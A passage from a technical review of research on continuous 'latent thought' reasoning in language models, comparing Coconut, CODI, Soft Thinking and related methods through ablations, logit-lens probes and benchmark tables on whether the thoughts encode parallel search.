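| Model | Written steps | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
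| GPT-2 (124M) | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The largest drop was one percentage point, or three of the 300 test questions. The GPT-2 result comes from a single training seed, but three separately trained SmolLM2 models gave the same result, so an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain it.

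To read the thoughts, they divided the categories in each question into four groups: the correct next step, its wrong neighbours, the final answer and everything else. In fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer had most of the probability from the first position they read, and this did not change from one thought to the next. In the model that wrote out its steps, the correct next category was the most probable at first, and the final answer overtook it only at the end. They conclude that fine-tuned GPT-2 finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from one thought to the next.

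This fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 scored 95.5 per cent after the same curriculum with nothing in place of the written steps. It is harder to reconcile with the several branches that Hao and colleagues saw in the same kind of model. However, they cut the latent reasoning short and made the model write its next step, whereas Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read the thoughts directly. A model that already has the answer may still divide probability among several steps when it has to write one.

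The exceptions may be the 17 of 500 test questions that fine-tuned GPT-2 got right with its thoughts and wrong without them. The final answers to these questions had a probability of only about 25 to 35 per cent, so the question alone was not enough for the model to predict the answer confidently.

### Models trained from scratch

For the second group, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used the simplified ProsQA of Zhu and colleagues. Their models had 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each. In the two-layer model, the correct next node had the most probability at the intermediate steps, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. The final answer did not dominate from the start.

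The paper's main text reports the effect of removing the thoughts for a single set of models, and an appendix reports the average effect over three seeds.

| Layers | Main text, with / without thoughts | Three seeds, with thoughts | Three seeds, without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% / 13.8% | 96.0 ± 0.9% | 30.9 ± 8.4% |
| 4 | 96.2% / 16.0% | 96.9 ± 1.2% | 33.2 ± 25.0% |
| 8 | 95.2% / 53.0% | 83.4 ± 2.5% | 67.9 ± 5.5% |
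| 12 | 91.2% / 34.1% | 71.7 ± 8.8% | 54.4 ± 23.4% |

The two sets of results agree for shallow models and disagree for deep ones. With 12 layers, the main text's model is accurate and relies on its thoughts, while the three seeds average 20 points lower and removing the thoughts reduces their accuracy much less. The three runs vary too little for the main text's 91.2 per cent to be one of them, and the same is true of the 13.8 per cent for two layers.

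The paper also interprets the deep models in two ways. The main text says that extra depth does not lead to shortcuts, but the appendix says that deeper models can extract the answer without latent tokens. The readings support the appendix's interpretation. On three-step questions, the 8-layer and 12-layer models showed the final answer early, without passing through the intermediate nodes, much as fine-tuned GPT-2 did.

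Depth matters for the comparison with GPT-2, which has 12 layers. The sharpest contrast is between this pretrained model, which scores 99.0 per cent without thoughts, and a two-layer model trained from scratch, which scores 13.8 per cent. For 12-layer models trained from scratch, the effect of removing the thoughts is 57 points in the main text but averages 17 points over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 27.

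### How a two-way question can score 13.8 per cent

The two-layer model scored 13.8 per cent on ProsQA, where guessing between the two candidates would score 50 per cent. This is probably because these models could output any node and often output one that was not a candidate, though the paper does not give this explanation. A model limited to the two candidates could score so far below chance only by using information about which was right. The results for very narrow models also support this explanation. An 8-layer model with a width of 8 scored under 25 per cent even with its thoughts.

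During the curriculum, the model learned to name nodes further along the path when it had more thoughts, and it never trained without any. With the thoughts removed, it may therefore name a node near the start, which would lower its score even if it had enough information to choose between the candidates.

If this is right, the drops of 80 points and one point can't be compared directly, because the test for the fine-tuned models ruled out every answer except the two candidates. Zhu and colleagues provide a better estimate of how much thoughts help a two-layer model. Their two-layer models scored about 75 per cent when trained to answer directly, which puts the gain from thoughts at about 20 points, still a large difference on a two-way question. Scoring only the two candidates in both groups would make the results comparable.

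### What else differs between the two groups

The starting weights are only one of several differences.

| | Fine-tuned models | Models trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Pretrained on general text | Random |
| Layers | 12 in GPT-2 | 2 to 12 |
| Vocabulary | The model's full vocabulary | 40 tokens |
| First stage of training | Complete written solutions | One thought, then one node |
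| Target after the thoughts | All remaining steps and the answer | The next node only |
| Test without thoughts | Choice between two candidates | Apparently any node |

To test one of these differences, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a second group of small models from scratch on complete written solutions before starting the latent curriculum. These models put slightly more probability on the correct next node, but the wrong neighbours still had a clear share. So training on complete written solutions does not by itself remove superposition.

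That practice covered one task in a 40-token vocabulary, so it is a poor substitute for pretraining on general text. The paper suggests that general pretraining makes a model commit to a single token in its last layers, and it reports separate experiments on how pretrained models process mixed inputs. The control also did not change what the model had to predict after its thoughts. Rewarding the answer at every stage of training, as GPT-2's training did, encourages a model to find the answer in one pass if it can.

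### Changing the curriculum and keeping the pretrained model

Several studies from 2026 vary the training procedure without changing the starting weights. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained versions of pretrained GPT-2 to separate the effect of the curriculum from that of feeding hidden states back in as inputs. One version followed Coconut's curriculum but replaced the thoughts with learned filler tokens, so no hidden states were fed back. Another kept the thoughts but drew 30 per cent of its training examples from other stages of the curriculum. They also tested CODI, which has no staged curriculum. It trains continuous thoughts by matching the model's hidden states near the answer to those it has when it writes out its steps.

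| Training | ProsQA, with / without thoughts | School mathematics, with / without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 79.0% | 41.9% |
| Coconut | 98.0% / 97.8% | 35.7% / 7.7% |
| Same curriculum, filler tokens | 95.4% / 95.6% | 26.4% / 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% / 91.8% | 30.8% / 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% / 80.0% | 41.8% / 25.6% |

The ProsQA scores confirm that Coconut's advantage over written steps comes mostly from the curriculum, which also accounts for the apparent search. Aswal and colleagues repeated the test that makes the model write its next step after one or two thoughts. In the version with filler tokens, as in Coconut, probability on the nodes that lead to the answer rose from the first position to the second, and the spread over candidates narrowed. Since the filler version never feeds a hidden state back, this pattern cannot be evidence of a search that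 continues from one thought to the next.

Coconut has the search pattern but doesn't need its thoughts. The mixed-stage version lost 4.2 points without its thoughts, the only clear drop on ProsQA, so it makes some use of them. But the probability it assigned to the candidates fell with depth, so it doesn't have the search pattern.

Activation patching gave similar results. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts from the original run into a run on a different question recovered none of the original output, while copying the activations at the question's positions recovered most of it. The thoughts still had some effect, since greatly amplifying certain directions in them changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions did. On mathematics, copying all the thoughts together recovered more than copying the question's activations.

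The mathematics results also show how much a removal test depends on what the model was trained on. Without its thoughts, Coconut scored 7.7 per cent, less than half of the 16.5 per cent that Hao and colleagues got from a GPT-2 trained to answer directly, so some of the loss must come from the unfamiliar format. Removing the thoughts from the mixed-stage version raised its score to nearly that of written steps. This version had also trained on examples with complete written solutions, so it probably went back to writing them.

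### When fine-tuned models stop following the path

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) looked for the point in training when GPT-2 begins to ignore the path. They changed one link in each of 405 ProsQA questions to make the other candidate correct, then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly switched its answer.

The fully trained Coconut model switched in 17 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for a model that wrote out its steps and 0.3 per cent for a model trained to answer directly. The Coconut model scored 97 per cent when an edit left the answer unchanged, so edited questions did not simply confuse it. It must have been using some feature of the question that remains when one link is removed. ProsQA's graphs contain two families of nodes, so the model might, for example, pick the candidate that mostly belongs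 to the same family as the starting name. Jin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

As training moved from the second stage of the curriculum through the third, Coconut's accuracy rose from 72.8 to 90.6 per cent, while its rate of switching fell from 69.5 to 28.3 per cent. The rate fell most steeply for three-step questions, which lose their last written step at the third stage. When Jin and colleagues held the model at the second stage for six more passes through the data, the fall came six passes later. Removing the written steps is therefore the likely cause, since the weights had the same pretraining throughout.

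They then gave each thought its own target, the first token of the category that the replaced step would have reached. With this change, the final switching rate was 30 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in a matching run without it, and accuracy was also higher.

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports a stronger effect from adding noise to the thoughts of Coconut variants on ProsQA. Standard Coconut scored 97.8 per cent with and without noise. The paper also tested two changes to the curriculum, which were reusing data from earlier stages and rewarding only the next step in the early stages, not later steps or the answer. Either change alone left the model almost unaffected by noise. With both, it scored 93.6 per cent on clean thoughts and 4.4 per cent on noisy ones.

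Rewarding only the next step resembles the training of the from-scratch models. If these variants started from pretrained weights, as Coconut normally does, a change of curriculum can make a pretrained model depend on its thoughts, without training from scratch. The score of 4.4 per cent is again far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the noise probably made the model name something other than the two candidates. The score also doesn't show whether the thoughts use superposition, because a thought that held only the correct next node would be just as vulnerable to noise.

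Asking a model to choose between two answers seems in itself to encourage shortcuts. Jin and colleagues trained separate Coconut models on the same mathematics problems. One chose between two possible answers, and the other had to produce the number. As training went on, replacing the thoughts with noise changed fewer of the first model's answers and more of the second's. The answer format can't explain the contrast between fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch, however, because both groups chose between two answers.

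A direct test of the training route would train both pretrained and randomly initialized models with each of the two curricula, keeping the vocabulary, depth and removal test the same. It would also need two controls included in *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), one with a curriculum of increasing difficulty but no continuous thoughts, and one with continuous thoughts at full difficulty from the start.

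### Width and depth

Some models learn to work without their latent thoughts even when they start from random weights. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models of four shapes from scratch, making the deeper ones narrower so that each had about 15 million weights. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Layers | Width | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 ± 0.9% | 30.9 ± 8.4% |
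| 4 | 544 | 91.8 ± 4.9% | 39.7 ± 20.8% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 ± 4.3% | 73.2 ± 1.4% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 ± 7.1% | 70.0 ± 6.3% |

The 12-layer model gains only 2.4 points from its thoughts, about the same as the fine-tuned models, and is much less accurate than they are. Its score is close to the 75 per cent that two-layer models reach by answering directly, so it may have learned a partial shortcut and stopped improving.

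The paper concludes that vector width matters far more than depth. With two layers, accuracy rose from 67.1 per cent at a width of 128 to 75.4 at 256, 91.6 at 384 and 96.7 at 768. The best evidence comes from narrow models. At widths of 64 or less, no number of layers up to 12 brought accuracy above 68.3 per cent, and removing the thoughts made almost no difference.

This fits the theory of parallel search, in which each node needs its own direction in the vector. The paper's theoretical minimum is on the order of 28, the approximate width of the graphs, but the trained models needed more than ten times that, possibly because they divide the vector's width among eight attention heads. At a width of 256, each head has only 32 numbers to distinguish 40 tokens.

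The comparison at equal size is weaker evidence, because depth and width change together. At a fixed width of 384, accuracy was 91.6 per cent with two layers, 90.5 with four and 81.6 with eight. With 12 layers, the three-seed average was 72.4 per cent at a width of 320 and 71.7 at 768, so more than doubling the width did not improve accuracy. The added depth therefore seems to account for most of the drop in accuracy in the wider models. The exception is the 12-layer model in the main text, which scored 91.2 per cent at a width of 768. The paper does not explain why it did so much better than the three later runs.

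A deep model can carry out several steps within one pass, as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing transformer does, so less has to be passed on through its thoughts. That would explain why the answer appears early in deep models of both kinds. It doesn't explain why the ones trained from scratch were less accurate, which may have more to do with the difficulty of training a deep model on a small set of problems.

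### What a spread of probabilities can show

Shallow models trained from scratch leave some probability on the wrong neighbours, but uncertainty alone could produce this split. Applying the output matrix to a thought shows what the model would predict on its training task, which is to name the next node. If the model hasn't yet determined which of two neighbours leads to the answer, its best prediction divides the probability between them.

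Suppose the two neighbours are equally likely to be right. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. A model that gives one of them 0.9 and the other 0.1 has an average loss of

½(−log 0.9) + ½(−log 0.1) ≈ 1.20

Training therefore pushes an uncertain model towards an even split, whether or not it ever follows both branches.

Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence of a search, at least in a two-layer model, with their attention measurements. They also repeated the training with three seeds and measured the inner product between each thought and the vectors of different nodes. After the first thought, the inner product averaged 5.1 to 5.4 for nodes on the frontier of the search, 6.4 to 6.8 for nodes on the correct path, and slightly below zero for nodes the search had not reached. After the fourth, the averages were 9.0 to 9.6 for the correct path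 and 2.1 to 2.3 for the frontier. In all three runs, the alternatives were present early and had mostly faded by the end.

Removing whole thoughts can't show whether the model uses more than one option, because losing the correct branch would alone ruin the answer. A sharper experiment would remove only one wrong neighbour's direction from a thought and check whether the nodes beyond that neighbour disappear from the next thought. The most informative questions would be those where a wrong neighbour is strongest after the first thought but the model still answers correctly. If removing the weaker, correct neighbour made the model fail on these questions, it must have been keeping and using a second option.

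### Larger models and more thoughts

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on the logic questions of ProntoQA. They trained each model once with written steps and once with five continuous thoughts. They then tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by making it answer one question with the reasoning it had produced for another.

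| Model | Written steps, own / swapped | Thoughts, own / swapped | Answers changed, written steps / thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% / 43.4% | 60.9% / 61.0% | 52.8% / 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% / 25.3% | 39.7% / 40.6% | 73.1% / 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% / 37.3% | 71.3% / 69.9% | 62.3% / 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% / 23.7% | 74.4% / 71.0% | 74.9% / 23.1% |

Swapping the thoughts never lowered accuracy by more than 3.4 points, so the models were not relying on them for information about the question. The thoughts still had some influence, since swapping them changed 8 to 23 per cent of the answers. These changes must have corrected about as many answers as they made wrong, or replaced one wrong answer with another.

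The contrast with written steps is probably smaller than it looks. Written reasoning often states its conclusion, so a model that copies the conclusion from another question's reasoning will usually be wrong. The models had also learned to produce thoughts for logic puzzles, not for exam questions, many of which depend on recalling a fact. Their thoughts may have been useless on MMLU even if they helped on ProntoQA, where Zhang and colleagues did not run the swap.

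If thoughts carried successive steps of a calculation, more of them should help with longer problems. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Coconut on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a large set of school mathematics problems. The training kept three rounds of the curriculum and added more thoughts in each round. With 6, 9, 12, 15 and 21 thoughts, accuracy was 32.7, 33.5, 31.3, 32.4 and 32.7 per cent. These figures show no trend, although the paper describes them as a modest improvement. Coconut's speed advantage over written steps shrank from 3.1 times to 1.4 times as thoughts were added.

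Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 34.1 per cent when trained to answer directly, and none of the Coconut versions beat that. With written steps, it scored 60.5 per cent. In GPT-2, by contrast, latent thoughts had doubled the score on this kind of problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers to GPT-2's 12, so it may already do in one pass the extra computation that the thoughts provided in the smaller model.

Amos and colleagues also tested two-hop factual questions. When the fine-tuning data contained the necessary facts, the model scored 33.7 per cent with Coconut, 33.5 per cent when answering directly and 54.8 per cent with written steps. Coconut feeds the hidden state back to the first layer, which should have helped with the second lookup, but it improved on answering directly by only 0.2 percentage points.

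*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested a three-layer model trained with CODI on a chain of 31 updates to a number. Raising the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 did not reliably lengthen the part of the chain that the model worked through step by step. The kind of problems in the training data seemed to affect that length more.

Other training methods do produce larger pretrained models that use their thoughts. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) reports that replacing the thoughts with pause tokens throughout training lowered a 3-billion-weight model's score by 11.3 points. Ignoring the thoughts only at test time lowered that model's score by 9.1 points and an 8-billion-weight model's by 6.5. How the thoughts were constructed mattered a great deal. When the 8-billion-weight model was trained without the stage that fuses extra information into each thought, it scored 45.3 per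 cent, below the 61.6 per cent it reached with pause tokens and no continuous thoughts.

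## Feeding mixed tokens to models never trained on them

The models in these comparisons all had some training with continuous thoughts. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, skipped the training and gave existing models a blend of words as input. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who swapped thoughts between exam questions.)

Instead of picking one token at each step, Soft Thinking feeds back an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the model's own output probabilities:

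next input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + ...

If the model gives "wug" a probability of 60 per cent and "zug" 40 per cent, its next input is 0.6 times the vector for "wug" plus 0.4 times the vector for "zug". This blend is called a soft token. Zhang and colleagues blended only the 10 or 15 most probable tokens. When the marker that ends the reasoning becomes the most probable token, the model goes back to choosing one token at a time and writes its answer.

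They blended embeddings because large models usually can't use their own final hidden states as inputs. When they tried Coconut's feedback on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, without first training the model to use it, the model solved no problems and always ran to the length limit.

### The claim and the reported gains

Zhang and colleagues say that a soft token preserves a "superposition" of possible next steps, so the model can explore several lines of reasoning at once. Their argument starts from the exact probability of an answer, which is a sum over every word the model might have written first:

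P(answer) = sum over words of P(word) × P(answer given that word)

Soft Thinking replaces this sum with one calculation on the weighted average of the words. Suppose "wug" has weight 0.6 and would lead to the answer "blicket" with probability 0.9, while "zug" has weight 0.4 and would lead to it with probability 0.1. The exact sum is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The blend gives 0.58 only if the model responds to each word in proportion to its weight. If the model responds only to "wug", the blend gives 0.9.

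The evidence for the claim is benchmark scores. QwQ-32B's average on three mathematics tests and one science test rose from 83.84 to 86.32 per cent, and its correct solutions were 11.6 per cent shorter. The biggest gain was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 76.88 to 83.33 per cent, or about two more problems solved.

The gain also depends on a rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for a set number of steps in a row. Zhang and colleagues added it because soft tokens could make a model repeat itself until it reached its length limit. Without the rule, QwQ-32B scored 73.33 per cent on AIME, less than with ordinary reasoning. The researchers tried 16 combinations of settings for the rule and reported the best result, which favours Soft Thinking in a comparison where the scores differ by two problems.

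Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reran the method on QwQ-32B and found no gain. The model scored about 76 per cent on AIME 2024 with soft tokens and 77.3 per cent without them. On MATH-500, it scored at most 96.8 per cent with soft tokens and 97.1 per cent without them.

### Replacing a soft token with its top word

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then looked inside QwQ-32B while it worked. Every 50 tokens, they applied the logit lens at five of its 64 layers and calculated the entropy of the result:

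H = −(sum of p log p)

Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. If soft tokens kept several candidates alive, entropy should stay higher with them than with ordinary tokens. The two profiles were almost identical, both falling to nearly zero at the last layer. (The main plots use five chosen problems, although their caption gives 500, but the appendix reports the same pattern on full test sets.)

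The two runs could have written different solutions, so the researchers also replaced one soft token at a time with its most probable word, left the earlier soft tokens in place, and compared the hidden states. The average cosine similarity was 0.996.

That figure is less impressive once we know how little mixing there was to begin with. The weights in the soft tokens had a mean entropy of 0.18 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A token made of three words with weights 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 has an entropy of

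−(0.97 ln 0.97 + 0.02 ln 0.02 + 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.15

If a mixed token already has 97 per cent of its weight on one word, replacing it with that word would hardly change the hidden states, however the model handles mixtures in which several words have substantial weight.

The mean may also hide a lot of variation, since the standard deviation was 0.34. If three quarters of the soft tokens were pure and a quarter were even splits between two words, the mean would be 0.17 and the standard deviation 0.30, close to the reported values. So there may have been a fair number of real mixtures, but the average similarity is little help in judging them. When QwQ-32B split its probability between candidates, they were often prepositions or punctuation marks, and a blend of two kinds of bracket, for example, doesn't represent two lines of reasoning.

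To force more mixing, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the top 3, 10 or 15 words equal weights. The hidden states in the middle layers still came close to those for the top word alone. But with three equal words, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 94.0 per cent, and the outputs were about a quarter longer than with ordinary tokens. Zhang and colleagues had found far worse damage when they averaged the top five words equally. In their test, QwQ-32B solved under 7 per cent of the AIME problems. Neither result should have happened if the model simply read each blend as its top word, so the other words evidently affect the computation. Here they seem to act mostly as interference.

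### One line of reasoning at a time

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, ran a fairer test of blends, in which both words were serious candidates. They chose steps where QwQ-32B's two most likely words led to very different predictions, and weighted the words 0.6 and 0.4. They ran the model on the blend and on each word separately, then used the logit lens to count how many of the top words from each single-word run also appeared in the blended run.

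Words from both runs appeared over the first two or three layers. The overlap with the first word's run then kept rising until it was complete, while overlap with the second word's run shrank. The model seems to start on both continuations and drop one before the pass ends. The lens could miss a second candidate that the model keeps in some other form. But the blended input clearly contained two, so this result is better evidence of collapse than the 0.996.

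Wu and colleagues also compared predictions at nearly a million reasoning steps. The soft token usually produced almost the same prediction as its top word, and often a completely different prediction than its second word. Over many steps, this should make Soft Thinking resemble greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable word. Soft Thinking's text did overlap more with greedy text than ordinary sampled text did.

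They tested whether randomness would help, using the Gumbel-Softmax method. It adds a random number g to the log of each probability before turning the results back into weights:

weight of word i = exp((gᵢ + log pᵢ) / τ) / (sum of the same expression over all words)

The temperature τ controls how evenly the weight spreads. The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming.

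| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50% | 71.57% | 72.13% | 79.55% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35% | 82.64% | 80.06% | 83.04% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99% | 76.85% | 79.21% | 83.41% |

For the DeepSeek model, Soft Thinking scored about the same as greedy decoding, as Wu and colleagues would expect. Their explanation fits QwQ-32B less well, since that model did slightly better with greedy decoding than with sampling but lost more than two points with Soft Thinking. Something else must have lowered its score, perhaps the unfamiliar inputs.

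The noise recovered between three and seven points. But it also makes the word with the largest weight a random draw from the model's own probabilities, exactly as in ordinary sampling. If the model follows only that word, noisy Soft Thinking is ordinary sampling with a little of the other words mixed in. The scores fit this, since they are at most about one point above those for ordinary sampling.

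### Training a model to commit to one word

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues propose that next-word training causes the collapse. During pretraining, every input is a single word and the model is trained to predict a single next word. It therefore learns to keep words distinct and treats a blend as whichever word is nearest.

To test this, they fed Pythia-1B, a small open model, equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. Entropy fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens they mixed. In a copy with random weights, entropy stayed near its maximum in every layer. In the published versions of Pythia saved during pretraining, final-layer entropy fell gradually as training went on.

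This links the fall in entropy to pretraining, but entropy can fall without the model losing the mixture, because the last layer predicts the next word. If "wug" and "zug" are both likely to be followed by a full stop, a model that represents both perfectly will still put nearly all its probability on the full stop. Training rewards confident correct predictions, so final-layer entropy would fall over pretraining even if the model never received a mixture.

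The random copy is a weak control for a related reason. An untrained model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, which for about 50,000 tokens gives an entropy of nearly 11 nats. Preserving a choice between two words needs only 0.69 nats, so the random copy's high entropy doesn't show that it preserved anything. Because the trained model's entropy falls in the last layers, its earlier layers could still hold several candidates.

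Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, avoids much of this problem by measuring where the hidden state lies between two known endpoints. In one prompt, the model has to say whether something is hot or cold, and the position for that something holds a blend of "lava" and "fridge". If h(w) is the hidden state when the blend has weight w on "lava", the recovered weight is

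α(w) = (h(w) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

The value α(w) is 0 for "fridge" and 1 for "lava", where w is the weight on "lava" in the blend. If a model preserves the blend, α(w) = w. Backour turned the results for 1,000 such prompts into a score, where 1 means exact preservation and 0 means the state jumps from one word to the other at equal weights.

| Depth | Qwen3.5-4B, trained | Qwen3.5-4B, random weights | Gemma 4 E4B, trained | Gemma 4 E4B, random weights |
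|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One eighth | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| One quarter | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Half | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Final layer | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The trained models lose much of the mixture within the first quarter of their layers, so the last layers can't be the main cause. The random copies also distort the mixture, but much less. Larger trained models scored lower, from 0.63 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.13 for the one with 27 billion weights. The random copies' scores also fell with model size, but more slowly.

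These results support the idea that training makes models commit to one word, and they suggest that larger models won't avoid this. They can't show which part of training is responsible, because they compare a finished model with random weights. The Pythia checkpoints do track pretraining alone, but with the weaker entropy measure. Tracking the recovered weight during pretraining would test the explanation directly, but nobody has done this.

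### Collapse from the feedback itself

Backour also shows that Soft Thinking could lose a mixture even in a network that preserved it. Suppose the final hidden state is an exact blend of what "wug" and "zug" would each have produced. The output matrix then blends their scores in the same proportions, but softmax exponentiates the scores, which changes the proportions. The next soft token uses the changed proportions, and the change compounds.

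Backour follows two branches, A and B, and writes u for the lead of A, so u is 0 for an even mixture, 1 for pure A and −1 for pure B. If neither branch has an overall advantage, one step gives

new u = tanh(L × u / 2)

L measures how strongly each branch prefers its own next word to the other's. The critical value is L = 2, where each branch favours its own word by about 7.4 to 1. When L is above 2, small leads grow. With L = 4, for example, a mixture that starts with 60 per cent for A goes to 69, 82, 93 and 97 per cent in four steps. When L is below 2, leads shrink until mixtures that started at 70 to 30 and 30 to 70 look the same, so the model instead loses the information about which branch was ahead.

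In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, the measured L was mostly above 2. Backour also lowered L artificially and found that the behaviour switched near 2, but calculated the outcome with the same kind of equation, so this test adds little to the measurements. Given the measured values, a collapse over many steps of Soft Thinking doesn't by itself show that the network discards the second word, although the single-pass experiments do point that way. Coconut avoids this particular problem by feeding back the hidden state without applying softmax.

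### Reinforcement learning with soft tokens

If models fail with blends because they never trained on them, training might help. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, needs the model to try different solutions to the same problem, but Soft Thinking gives the same reasoning every time for a given problem. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding random noise to each soft token.

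The study compared three ways of training Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. "Hard" training used ordinary tokens, "soft" training used noisy blends of tokens, and "fuzzy" training used noisy blends that were almost entirely one token. The table gives MATH-500 results for Llama 3.2 3B, trained on MATH problems and tested with ordinary tokens.

| Training | First answer correct | At least one of 32 correct |
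|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 82.0% |
| Hard | 49.1% | 78.7% |
| Fuzzy | 48.5% | 81.5% |
| Soft | 44.5% | 82.2% |

Across models and datasets, hard, soft and fuzzy training did about equally well on the first answer, but soft and fuzzy training usually did better over 32 attempts. In this example, both mostly kept the variety the model had before training, while hard training reduced it. Fuzzy training got nearly all of that benefit with almost no blending, so the benefit probably comes from the noise.

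Butt and colleagues also found that models generally did best with ordinary tokens at test time, even after training with soft tokens. If the models had learned to follow several branches in a soft token, switching to ordinary tokens should have made them perform worse. Butt and colleagues did not find the gains that Zhang and colleagues had reported from using soft tokens in models trained on ordinary ones. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) likewise uses mixed tokens mainly to add variety during training, and ordinary tokens afterwards.

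*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws several words at random at each step, usually three, and blends their embeddings. It does this both in training and at test time. After reinforcement learning, the method was best or joint best in 11 of 12 comparisons on mathematics tests.

Most of the gain from multiplex tokens came before any training. Averaged over six tests, a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model scored 35.8 per cent with ordinary reasoning, 40.5 with untrained multiplex tokens and 41.6 after training with them. Training with ordinary tokens raised the score to only 37.7. These runs were limited to 4,096 tokens. When Tang and colleagues raised the limit to 5,120 for ordinary reasoning without training, it scored 39.6 per cent, which closed most of the gap with untrained multiplex tokens. Much of the multiplex advantage may therefore come from finishing in fewer tokens.

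A model that follows only the heaviest word could also benefit. If a word has a probability of 60 per cent, at least one of three draws will pick it 94 per cent of the time, and the default weighting then gives it the most weight. The method would act like more cautious sampling, but that doesn't easily explain the results over many attempts. On AIME 2025, the trained multiplex model solved about 55 per cent of problems at least once in 1,024 tries, compared with about 40 per cent for the model trained on ordinary tokens. This could be because training preserved more variety, which may also explain the results of Butt and colleagues, or because the model really does reason in parallel. Repeating the 0.6 and 0.4 test on the trained multiplex model would help to distinguish these explanations.

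*SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains models on soft tokens with Gumbel noise, repeats the claim about parallel paths but concedes that soft tokens are still limited in what they can express, and that unfamiliar ones can make the reasoning degrade or repeat. Wu and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning alone could produce parallel reasoning. It builds on what the base model can already do, and the models they examined never followed two branches in parallel, so there was no such behavior to reward. They suggest changing pretraining instead, for example by having models predict several tokens at once.

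## Latent thoughts that carry readable intermediate results

Fine-tuned models do not need their continuous thoughts on ProsQA, but the GPT-2 model that Aswal and colleagues fine-tuned with CODI lost accuracy on school mathematics without them. On mathematics problems, the thoughts of fine-tuned models often contain the intermediate results that a person would write down, though it is less clear how much these results help the models.

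### How CODI trains a model

Shen, Yan and colleagues introduced CODI in 2025. It relies on self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself working under easier conditions. In teacher mode, the model writes out its steps and then the answer. In student mode, the same model produces a fixed number of continuous thoughts and then the answer. As *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* explains, the training adds up three losses, each with its own weight:

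total loss = teacher loss + student loss + distance

The teacher loss rewards correct steps and a correct answer, and the student loss rewards only a correct answer. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two modes' hidden states just before the answer. This term adjusts only the student mode, so the teacher's state does not drift towards the student's.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) includes a problem in which Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The teacher writes 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, and its hidden state before the answer reflects these steps. The student has to reach nearly the same state without writing any of them.

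This training does not specify what any single thought should contain. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network before feeding it back.

### Stopping early and answering directly

Dilgren and Wiegreffe fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with both methods, using six latent thoughts. They ended the latent reasoning early, after zero to five thoughts, and checked whether the answer changed. The models rarely needed any thoughts to reach their usual answer on the two logic tests, but every model needed at least some on school mathematics.

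A second experiment makes the thoughts look less valuable. The researchers trained new models to answer in three ways: directly, after written steps, or after continuous thoughts. They used the same problems and solutions for all three, so comparing them isolates what the thoughts add when the model answers. The table shows the results for school mathematics.

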